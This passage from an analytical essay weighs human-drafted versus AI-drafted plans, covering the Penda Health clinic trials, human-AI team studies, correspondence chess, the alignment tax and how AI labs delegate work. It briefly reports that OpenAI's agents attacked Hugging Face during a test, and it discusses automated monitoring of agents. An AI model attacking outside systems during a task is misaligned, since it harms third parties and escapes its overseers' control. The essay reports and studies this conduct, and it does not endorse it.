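A deadline shorter than the review time *r* also rules out human review. When an incoming missile leaves ten seconds to choose a defence, a person can approve an AI system's plan but can't check it. Having the AI propose keeps meaningful human control only when the deadline falls between *r* and *h* + *c*. If careful review takes 15 minutes, that range is 15 to 21 minutes. If review takes only two minutes, it is 2 to 21 minutes.

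People can still write the slower plan and leave the fast decisions within it to a machine. A signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time. NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* explains that for 28 years human drivers have planned routes in advance, setting waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. Between waypoints, Perseverance's onboard navigation system steers around obstacles.

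A hospital could do the same by having the officer write the evacuation plan months before a flood, including which road to use if the bridge closes. Dispatch software could then choose among the approved routes during the flood. Drafting would not delay the evacuation, but the plan would cover only the problems the officer had foreseen.

### Hiring more planners

Where there is enough time to draft, an organisation can recover lost throughput by hiring more drafters. It takes between ten and eleven drafters to match one reviewer who approves 30 plans an hour, but only 1.4 to match one who carefully reviews four an hour. Hiring works for many separate plans, such as one for each patient, but ten people can't write a single evacuation plan ten times faster, because its parts depend on one another.

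In GDPval, a task took $361 of professional time to do and $86 to review. As a rough estimate, requiring a human draft would add about $275 per task if every AI output were usable, and about $55 if the expert had to redo 61% of them, not counting the time spent answering a critique. In Gupta and colleagues' clinics, AI outlining saved between 37 and 670 rupees per case after software costs, depending on the doctor's pay.

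Some places can't hire more planners at any reasonable price. *Feasibility and impact of knowledge-based automated radiotherapy treatment planning* describes Uganda's only radiotherapy centre, which receives about 2,700 new cancer patients a year and has six medical physicists, one for every 450 patients. Planning radiotherapy by hand often takes hours or even days, according to *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (2026). If each patient needed a plan that took four hours to draft, each physicist would spend 1,800 hours a year on drafting, roughly a full-time job before any other duties. Training more physicists takes years, and in the meantime a rule requiring human drafts could delay treatment for some patients.

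## How much plan quality is lost when the machine may only criticise?

A required human draft takes time, and it can also make the finished plan worse. People who let a machine only criticise give up any lead it has as a planner. They also give up the chance to have it write many plans and keep the best. In return they get whatever its criticism adds to the human draft. With plan quality measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread,

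loss = d + s − k

where *d* is the machine's average lead over the person, *s* is what it gains by selecting among its own drafts, and *k* is what its criticism adds to the person's draft. The lead *d* is positive at some tasks and negative at others. Even where it is zero, quality suffers if *s* is larger than *k*.

### Keeping the best of many drafts

Suppose an AI planner's hospital evacuation plans take 12 hours to carry out on average, and the times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one hour. The best of 10 drafts can be expected to take about 1.5 hours less than average, the best of 100 about 2.5 hours less, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2 hours less. With 100 drafts, the hospital could expect a plan that takes about 9.5 hours, while an officer who has time for only one draft gets no such gain.

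But someone has to recognise the best draft. Let *r* be the correlation between a judge's scores and the plans' true quality, so that *r* is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. A plan that scores *z* standard deviations above average is then, on average, only *r* × *z* better than average, because luck accounts for the rest of its score. The expected gain from selection is therefore

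s = r × (expected best of n drafts)

| Drafts | r = 1 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.15 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.43 | 1.62 | 1.00 |

A judge with an *r* of 0.5 who picks from 1,000 drafts does no better than a perfect judge who picks from 12.

Baig and colleagues' test of judging research proposals gives a rough idea of realistic values of *r*. If scores are normally distributed, a judge picks the better of two random plans with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. The best AI model's 60% agreement with the experts corresponds to an *r* of 0.31, and the 77% agreement estimated for another human expert corresponds to 0.75. Both values are probably too high for ordinary work, because the test used only pairs in which one proposal was clearly better.

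On these figures, a person who reads 10 drafts gains more than an AI judge that picks from 1,000. But reading 10 drafts at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours, and in some jobs a person could write a plan in less time. A machine's ability to write many drafts is most useful when a quick test can replace the judge. A simulation can time 1,000 evacuations, and *r* will be close to 1 if the simulation models the roads and vehicles well. If it doesn't, selection will favour plans that the simulation overrates, including harmful ones.

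One planner's drafts also tend to resemble one another. If the quality of any two drafts is correlated at *c*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − c), so it halves when *c* is 0.75. Nearly all the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents tried against sycophancy belonged to one family, so the agents made far fewer independent attempts than total attempts.

### A better plan of another kind

A critic works from the officer's draft, which may rest on the wrong idea. Suppose the draft moves everyone by road in 12 hours. The critic points out that two convoys need the same bridge at the same time and that several ambulances sit idle, and the officer's repairs cut the time to 11 hours. A railway runs behind the hospital, and a plan built around trains would take eight hours. But moving only one ward by train would split the nurses between two routes and raise the time to 11.5 hours. An officer who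 makes one change at a time and keeps only those that help will never reach the railway plan. The 11-hour plan is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, although a better plan exists.

The critic could name the railway, but then it would supply the plan's central idea, and the officer would be reviewing an AI proposal. It could instead say only that an eight-hour plan exists. The officer would then know to stop refining the road plan, and the next draft would still be the officer's own, but they might not think of trains. The more strictly a hospital protects human authorship, the less a critic can help fix a draft that starts from the wrong idea.

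Sound criticism can also lead to small fixes when a plan needs rebuilding. Kirgis and colleagues' research agents received serious objections from AI reviewers and mostly responded by adding caveats. If a critic had only adjusted altitudes, some of the pilots who sketched their own routes would still have flown on the slower side of a storm and burned extra fuel.

A machine can get stuck in the same way if all 1,000 of its drafts are versions of the road plan. Even if the officer's draft is worse than most of these, it is then valuable because it may start from a different idea.

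### An AI critic in Kenyan clinics

Some of the best evidence on what critics achieve in daily work comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks the patient's record whenever an officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can open or ignore, or a red warning that the officer must acknowledge. The officer writes the treatment plan and decides whether to change it. But AI Consult also suggests an action with its warnings, so it proposes some steps as well as criticising.

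*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. If quality is normally distributed, that is an improvement of about 0.2 standard deviations. The physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, which hides part of any real improvement, so the real improvement, *k*, may have been nearer 0.4. For comparison, a perfect judge who picks the better of two drafts gains 0.56 standard deviations on average.

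The gain was small partly because AI Consult missed errors. The physicians still found an error in 34% of cases where its last rating of the treatment was green. Officers also ignored its warnings. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran silently. After Penda coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers, the share fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the other group.

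AI Consult seems to have improved the officers' first drafts too. Over the study, the share of visits in which its first verdict on at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who saw the verdicts, but stayed at 45–50% among those who never did. An officer who only approved the machine's plans might not learn as much. Visits did take longer with the tool, a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

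### Better records, but no clear benefit to patients

Better records matter only if patients do better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose officers had AI Consult did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups of patients at once. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes how they randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others across 16 Penda clinics. Each officer's patients formed one cluster, so no officer had to switch between working with and without the tool.

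Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Six family physicians then decided which cases counted as treatment failures. Failures included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned care elsewhere, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which patients had seen an officer with the tool.

In a review of 2,000 visits, treatment plans had 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating with the tool, and the diagnoses and notes improved by about as much. But treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics; at one, 329 patients saw officers with the tool and 24 saw officers without it. After adjusting for clinic and officer, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23% (95% confidence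 interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). This reduction was not statistically significant, and it appeared only after the adjustment.

The trial could detect only a large effect, because Agweyu and colleagues had designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. If every failure came from a treatment error and the tool prevented 13% of them, as in the earlier study, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.7%. Under the trial's assumptions about clustering and statistical power, detecting that fall would take roughly 130,000 patients, about 14 times as many as the trial enrolled.

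The outcome may also have been a poor measure of the tool's value. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up whatever the clinician does. Two weeks is also too short for some serious mistakes to become apparent. Michigan Public (2026) describes how a clinical officer, Njeri, suspected a heart defect in an infant and referred the child to a specialist. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day the child would have gone home. If Njeri had missed the defect, a phone call 14 days later might not have revealed it.

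Officers also left much good advice unused. The family physicians examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed 20% of the warnings and partly followed 57%, and the physicians considered 72% of the officers' responses unjustified. A more capable critic would not recover this part of the loss, because the officers did not fully use the right advice they already had.

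Neither Penda study let the AI write the treatment plan. The studies show what the AI's criticism added to the officers' work, but not how much better or worse its own plans would have been.

### When the weaker partner decides

Experiments that compare a person, an AI system and the two together come closer to measuring the loss. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them, using Hedges' *g*, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. Overall, the combinations did 0.64 better than people alone but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

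Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks that used the same experimental design. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the AI's answer 69%. In classifying bird images, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people who saw the AI's answer 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

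A short calculation shows why this gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a person overrides the AI in a share *o* of cases with two possible answers, and is right in a share *w* of those. Accuracy then changes by

o × (2w − 1)

so overriding helps only if the person is right more than half the time. If people had overridden a fifth of the AI's verdicts on hotel reviews and been right in 40% of those cases, accuracy would have fallen from 73% to 69%, as it did. An override chosen at random is right 27% of the time when the AI's accuracy is 73%, but only 5% of the time when it is 95%. To get from 5% to above half, a person has to be very good at sensing which answers are wrong.

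The underlying experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, before most of today's AI systems existed, and few tested critics. In over 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, and about 85% of the results came from choices between fixed options. Planning is more like the open-ended creation tasks, where the combinations did 0.19 better than the better partner alone. But that average comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance.

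The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included feedback on the correct answer after each case. The combinations did 0.12 better than the better partner with feedback and 0.17 worse without it, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. The combinations then did 0.30 better with feedback and 0.31 worse without it.

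These results are tentative, since no experiment randomly varied the feedback and only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. If Berger and colleagues are right, an evacuation officer will struggle to learn when to overrule an AI system, because real evacuations are too rare to provide much feedback. Practice in simulations might help.

### Chess after the engines won

Chess players get plenty of feedback, because every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw. They have also worked with stronger machines for longer than almost anyone. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match in which both could use a computer. According to the Internet Chess Club (2025), the format was meant to show that a human guiding a computer was the strongest combination.

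For about a decade, it seemed plausible that people working with chess engines could outplay engines alone. From 2005 to 2008, a series of "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of people and engines. *The Rise and Fall* reports that two amateurs won the first one against teams led by grandmasters. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine to grade 850 performances from these tournaments and about as many by engines playing alone in the same years. The freestyle players had 85 of the 100 best scores for choosing the later engine's preferred moves. On the average size of their errors, they were about level with the engines, with slightly less than half of the top places.

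Sponsors backed few freestyle tournaments after 2008, so most of the later evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to consider a move and may use engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023) describes how people used to win. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that left Edwards a pawn ahead, but the opponent could then have blocked the position and drawn. Edwards found a better plan, a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to calculate.

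Such wins have almost disappeared as engines have improved. The winner of the fifth world correspondence championship finished with +12, meaning 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with +2, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In the 33rd final, which ended in August 2025, 126 of the 136 games were draws (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The other ten were wins only because one player had died. Ten players shared the title, and the organisers could not find 17 qualified people willing to play in the next final.

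These draws show that dedicated experts with years of feedback can no longer add enough to an engine's play to beat one another. They don't show that people make engines play worse, because perfect play by both sides may well lead to a draw, and a player who adopts every engine move loses nothing. People may keep an advantage for longer in planning, where the computer often lacks some of the facts. A chess engine has the full position, whereas an officer may know something missing from the computer's data, such as that one ambulance driver refuses to cross the old bridge in the dark.

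In another respect, chess understates how much plan quality is lost when a machine is used only as a critic. Correspondence players can look at the engine's top-ranked move before choosing their own. Even if the engine only rejected inferior moves, a player could find its top-ranked move by trying every legal one, since most positions have only a few dozen. An officer planning an evacuation can't do the same, because there are too many possible plans to try.

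### Whether physicians will make AI perform worse

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla that applies this history to doctors. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their argument. They say AI already outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. Once AI is consistently better alone, they argue, a physician who steps in to correct its errors will probably make care worse. They expect AI to be ready to handle some medical tasks without a physician by 2030.

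A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, cited alongside the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. One proposed explanation is that experts tend to distrust an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. Another is that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to correct it.

Most of the comparisons between physicians and AI used simulated cases, as the four acknowledge. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) reproduces a later reply in which Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to a study of 461 real visits. An AI system questioned each patient online and recommended treatment. The physicians had access to its recommendations but made worse ones themselves. This is stronger evidence than a simulated case, but the physicians may not have read the recommendations, and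 Penda's officers often disregarded even warnings they had to acknowledge.

Wachter, also a physician, agrees that doctors may sometimes get in the way but thinks the essay neglects what they offer besides diagnosis and choice of treatment. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that doing better on measurable tasks doesn't necessarily improve patients' health, and cites the Kenyan trial, where the records improved but the outcome did not. That trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit, but his demand for comparisons that measure patients' outcomes is reasonable. Two of the essay's four authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI company that Neal Khosla runs.

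If the essay is right, its argument also counts against having the AI propose plans, because a person who changes an AI system's plan can make it worse too. Letting the AI write the first draft would then recover only part of the lost quality. In Everett and colleagues' trial, both groups of physicians scored below the AI alone, and their scores differed by only three points. For a hospital that will keep a person in charge either way, the quality lost by having a person write the first draft is that smaller difference between the two groups, which chance could explain.

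## Can organisations that keep human proposers compete?

A hospital that has its officer draft the evacuation plan takes more hours to produce it and may get a worse plan. A company with rivals can also lose customers to a competitor that lets AI do the drafting. AI safety researchers use the term alignment tax for the speed, money or ability that a safer arrangement gives up compared with a less safe one. Paul Christiano, who helped to spread the term, said in the 2019 talk *Current work in AI alignment* that researchers can reduce the tax or organisations can accept it. The case against human proposers is that a company that accepts the tax will lose to one that doesn't.

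### Why competition favours AI drafts

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) is the best-known version of this argument. It responds to a proposal to keep AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which supply information and leave every action to people. Google Maps is a tool AI because it suggests a route and the driver decides whether to take it, whereas an "agent AI" would drive the car.

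Branwen's economic argument applies Amdahl's law to people who supervise fast software, such as a high-frequency trading system. The faster the software gets, the more a firm gains by removing the person who slows it down. Eventually the gain may justify replacing that person with an AI that is faster or cheaper but worse in other respects.

People can also become the main source of mistakes. Branwen's example is engine-assisted chess, where players at first proposed moves and used the engine to check for blunders, then moved to choosing among the engine's suggestions. Branwen says the players' own errors began to decide games in about 2007, though the freestyle results suggest this happened slightly later.

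Branwen's economic argument against tool AI applies even more strongly to human drafting. A tool like Google Maps already plans the route. A program that may only criticise the driver's own route is more restricted than the tools Branwen expects to be outcompeted.

Branwen's other main argument is that agents become more intelligent than tools because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what to try next. The argument applies less well to critics, which can make the same choices while preparing a critique. A company could train one strong model and use it as a planner or as a critic, so restricting it to criticism need not make it weaker.

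Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act. The same seems true of firms, since a firm that lets AI draft plans can still ask a person whenever a person would do better. But it has to recognise those cases. In a study by Layton and colleagues, some pilots accepted the computer's poor route even though they could have drawn their own.

Branwen concedes that law, unusual situations, fear of rare disasters and failures that hit many systems at once may slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there".

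### Two firms that would both prefer a rule

Suppose two firms sell evacuation plans to hospitals, and each earns $10 million a year before paying for drafting. Human drafting costs each of them $1 million. If only one firm drops it, that firm becomes faster and cheaper and takes $3 million of the other's earnings. But AI-written plans occasionally fail badly, and each failure makes hospitals distrust both firms. Each firm that drops human drafting therefore costs both firms an average of $2 million a year.

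| Yearly profit, $ million | B keeps human drafts | B drops them |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human drafts | A 9, B 9 | A 4, B 11 |
| A drops them | A 11, B 4 | A 6, B 6 |

A earns $2 million more by dropping human drafts, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both drop them and earn $6 million each, although each would have earned $9 million if both had kept them. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

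Let *c* be the cost of human drafting, *m* the earnings that a firm takes by dropping it, and *h* the harm that each firm's AI drafts do to each firm. Dropping pays if *c* + *m* is greater than *h*, and the firms regret the outcome if 2*h* is greater than *c*. The dilemma therefore exists when

c/2 < h < c + m

In the example, the trap arises only if *h* is between $0.5 million and $4 million. If *h* is lower, human drafting isn't worth its cost even to the two firms together, and if it is higher, each firm would keep human drafts out of self-interest. If ten firms all suffered from one another's failures, the lower limit would fall to $0.1 million, so more competitors make the trap more likely.

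The example leaves out the patients, who would suffer most from a bad plan and whose losses the firms may never pay for. It also assumes that human drafting prevents the failures, which is doubtful if an AI critic rewrites much of the draft. If drafting prevents none of them, *h* is zero and competition removes a useless expense.

A firm would reverse its choice and keep human drafts if dropping them cost it more than $2 million a year, for example through a fine, a higher insurance premium or the loss of customers who want a human author.

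### What the leading AI companies delegate

AI companies are a good test of the argument, because they compete hard, have the best AI planners and say that they worry about losing control of them. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and in an October securities filing it put the figure for September at over 90%. Writing code isn't the same as planning, but Anthropic also says that in engineering, people supply the goal and "no longer need to supply the method", which makes the AI the proposer.

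Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the company's R&D Automation Index, which grades pieces of research work by how large a part Claude plays. The top three levels are collaborating, leading and working fully autonomously, according to a Korean summary of the post (Park, 2026). An AI leads when it makes more of the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, and did none of it fully autonomously. More than 90% was at the collaborating level or above, so Claude collaborated without leading on at least 64%. The index doesn't show who wrote the plans for the work on which it collaborated.

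Claude models did the rating, and a model may misjudge its own share of the credit. Park notes that a third party or another company's model would need to check Claude's ratings independently. A constant bias would distort the 26% more than it would distort the rise since February, which is too steep to dismiss easily.

The number of agents is another obstacle to human drafting. In August, about 30,000 agents were active at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone. If each needed one human-written plan a day, and a plan took 19 minutes as in DASH-3, the company would need nearly 1,200 people drafting full-time. Instead, automated monitors cover the agents' actions and people review about 50 cases a week.

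OpenAI describes a larger human role in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). It reports that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write, but that share is a poor measure of influence because plans are short. A 500-word plan that directs 100,000 words of code is only 0.5% of the text. OpenAI also counts deciding what to work on separately from designing the research, and an experiment plan is mostly design.

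The agents still need help. Over the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI measured the agents again for its November post, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. A person who intervenes corrects work that an agent has already begun, which is closer to reviewing a plan than to drafting one.

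At both companies, people still set goals and judge results, but neither company reports a rule that people must write the plans. This fits Branwen's prediction, but it doesn't prove that competition was the cause, because a laboratory with no rivals might also stop writing plans that its AI could write well enough.

How far a company would fall behind by keeping human drafts depends on how much AI progress speeds up when staff work faster. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and estimates that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger than the one it observes. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that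 people working about five times as fast would be enough. A company that gave up some of this speed would fall behind slowly if Anthropic is right, but could soon be well behind if Redwood is.

Outsiders can't easily answer this question, partly because competition gives developers a reason to withhold evidence about its effects. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers.

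### The dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026, AI leaders publicly disagreed about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

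Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

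There are serious arguments both for and against keeping people in charge. If an AI system makes life-critical decisions better than people do, leaving those decisions to people means more deaths, as Emanuel and colleagues argue about medicine. But people who hand over the power to decide may be unable to take it back when the AI turns out to be wrong, and a good record on past decisions can't rule that out.

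Amodei's distinction is useful for plans. Scheduling the convoys is a task, while deciding how much danger a frail patient should face is closer to governing. The distinction is less clear when tasks add up. An AI that leads a quarter of a company's research influences what the next AI will be like, even if people approved every project. Altman's and Wang's position also allows a great deal of delegation, since OpenAI's people are in charge mainly in that they set priorities and judge results. The dispute was about who holds final authority, and none of the three called for people to write the plans.

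### Where the tax is affordable

Planning may be too small a part of total costs for rivals to gain much by automating it. If a building company spends 2% of its budget on planning and human drafting triples that spending, its total costs rise by 4%. A company with a 20% profit margin can absorb this, but one with a 3% margin would make a loss unless it raised its prices.

The plan also affects the other 98% of the budget. If an AI planner could cut those costs by 5%, for example by leaving fewer cranes idle, keeping the human plan would cost the company another 4.9% of its original budget, which is more than the drafting itself costs. A small planning budget therefore protects human proposers only where the AI's plans are not much better than theirs.

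Many planners have no direct competitor. For example, no rival will offer to evacuate a hospital's patients during a flood at a lower price. A hospital, a fire service or a city government can pay for human drafting as long as its budget and deadlines allow. Armies have less freedom to do this, because an enemy that plans in seconds might act before a human has drafted a plan.

Customers may also pay for human authorship when it is part of the product. People still pay to watch chess between grandmasters whom a phone could beat. But few patients care who wrote the convoy schedule as long as it works.

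Insurers could exert more pressure, though not always in favour of human drafting. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover* that the American insurer W. R. Berkley had proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Such an exclusion would apply to an AI critic as well as an AI planner, so a hospital could avoid it only by using neither. To favour human proposers, an insurer would have to charge less to cover AI criticism than AI drafting.

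### What the law requires

Laws on AI mostly require oversight. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These duties are written for a person who judges output the machine has already produced.

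The EU AI Act counts software that dispatches ambulances or triages emergency patients as high-risk, so it might cover some evacuation tools. A hospital could still comply by having a competent officer review AI-written plans. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, until as late as December 2027 for many systems, and its proposal would not have required humans to draft the plans.

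Military rules also don't require a human to draft the plan. The US Defense Department's 2023 directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who chooses between AI-written courses of action, as in the Air Force's experiments, can exercise judgement without having written any of them.

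Professional rules for engineers come closer to requiring authorship. The code of ethics of the US National Society of Professional Engineers forbids engineers to sign plans "not prepared under their direction and control", a practice known as plan stamping. The rule would bar an engineer from signing a finished design from an unknown source, but it allows assistants to do the drafting under the engineer's direction, and an AI system might count as an assistant.

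Patent law encourages some organisations to keep human proposers but does not require it. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a US appeals court held that only a human being can be an inventor, so a drug company has a reason to keep people involved in conceiving its inventions. This incentive does not apply to plans that nobody would patent, such as a hospital's evacuation plan.

Research proposals have the clearest requirement for a human author. In July 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, announced in *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications* that it would not consider applications "substantially developed by AI" to be the applicants' original ideas. It also limited each lead researcher to six applications a year, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The cap may do more than the authorship rule to prevent large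 numbers of AI proposals, because it is much easier to count applications than to find out who wrote them.

### A rule for all competitors

A rule binding both firms would solve their problem, since both earn more if neither may drop human drafts. AI companies have made similar arguments about the pace of AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports the company's view that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. Anthropic wants a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down and verify that the others have too. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for voluntary slowdowns until the industry shares safety standards. He also wants outside auditors and governments to enforce the safety policies that companies now adopt voluntarily.

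Companies sometimes restrict their own work for safety without waiting for competitors to do the same. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. But restricting one kind of work can shift resources to another. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure systems, and the number of processors assigned to training that class of model fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A rule that required human drafts only for "major" plans might likewise lead companies to divide their work into minor plans.

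A rule on authorship would also be harder to enforce than a limit on pace. Anthropic calls computing power one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research, because inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. A finished plan doesn't show whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A firm could charge customers for human drafting, let an AI system write the plans, and keep both the customers and the $1 million. Competitors who suspected this would have less reason to obey the rule.

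### Human authors in name only

An organisation can fail to keep human proposers even if its managers want them. A hospital officer who has to write a plan by five o'clock can ask a chatbot for one, change some of the words and submit it as their own draft. This saves the officer most of the work, and the hospital may never find out.

Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with plans, but there is evidence from other kinds of writing. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of 44 online workers paid to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. In a follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, about 30% of workers given no instructions about AI used it. Asking workers not to use it, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut the share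 by about half. Summaries from workers asked not to use AI contained less of the essential information, so those who obeyed may have handed in worse work.

An evacuation officer has stronger reasons to follow the rule than those workers, who were doing small, low-paid jobs for strangers. But the officer also has a much better AI system available and is probably under more time pressure. Even in Everett and colleagues' supervised trial, some physicians who were supposed to answer first didn't.

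Human drafting is meant to limit the harm a critic can do by picking among eight drafts, but the limit fails if an AI system wrote any of them. If each author independently has a 30% chance of pasting in an AI draft, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. At 15%, the chance is still 73%.

Hidden AI drafting can also be riskier than openly letting the AI propose. A reviewer who knows a machine wrote the plan has a reason to look for the mistakes machines make. When the officer secretly pastes in an AI's plan, colleagues assume the officer thought it through, while the officer may be counting on the AI critic to find any faults. If the same model wrote the draft and the critique, it may miss its own errors, and no person will have studied the plan.

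A hospital can prevent most of this by having officers draft in a supervised room without AI, or by recording each document's changes as they type. An officer could still retype a chatbot's plan from a phone. Supervision and recording also cost money and erode goodwill, and an organisation that wants real human authorship has to count both effects as part of the tax.

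## Which other arrangements keep people in charge of plans at lower cost?

An officer has less reason to paste in a chatbot's plan if the hospital asks for less writing. Five arrangements keep a person in charge of the plan but differ in how much of it that person writes.

| Arrangement | What the person writes | What the AI can influence | Human time | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting limits | The goal and the limits a plan must respect | Everything the limits leave open | Short at first, then a review for every forgotten limit | Nobody states a limit that matters |
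| Sketching | The most important steps | All the other steps | Less than a full draft | The person accepts the added steps unread |
| Separate drafts | A full plan | Whatever the person changes after comparing | More than a full draft | The person drops a sound plan, or both drafts share an error |
| Open agency | The goal, then a choice between plans | All the content, and which plans look good | Reading a shortlist | AI proposers and critics share a blind spot or collude |
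| Selective drafting | Plans for grave cases and a random sample | Every other plan | Low on average | Somebody files a grave case as routine |

### Setting goals and limits

Writing down what a good plan must achieve usually takes less time than writing the plan. Grover, Sengupta and colleagues (2020), in *RADAR*, point to two early systems that worked this way, TRAINS and MAPGEN. In both, the planner made the plans and people advised it. MAPGEN planned work for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers.

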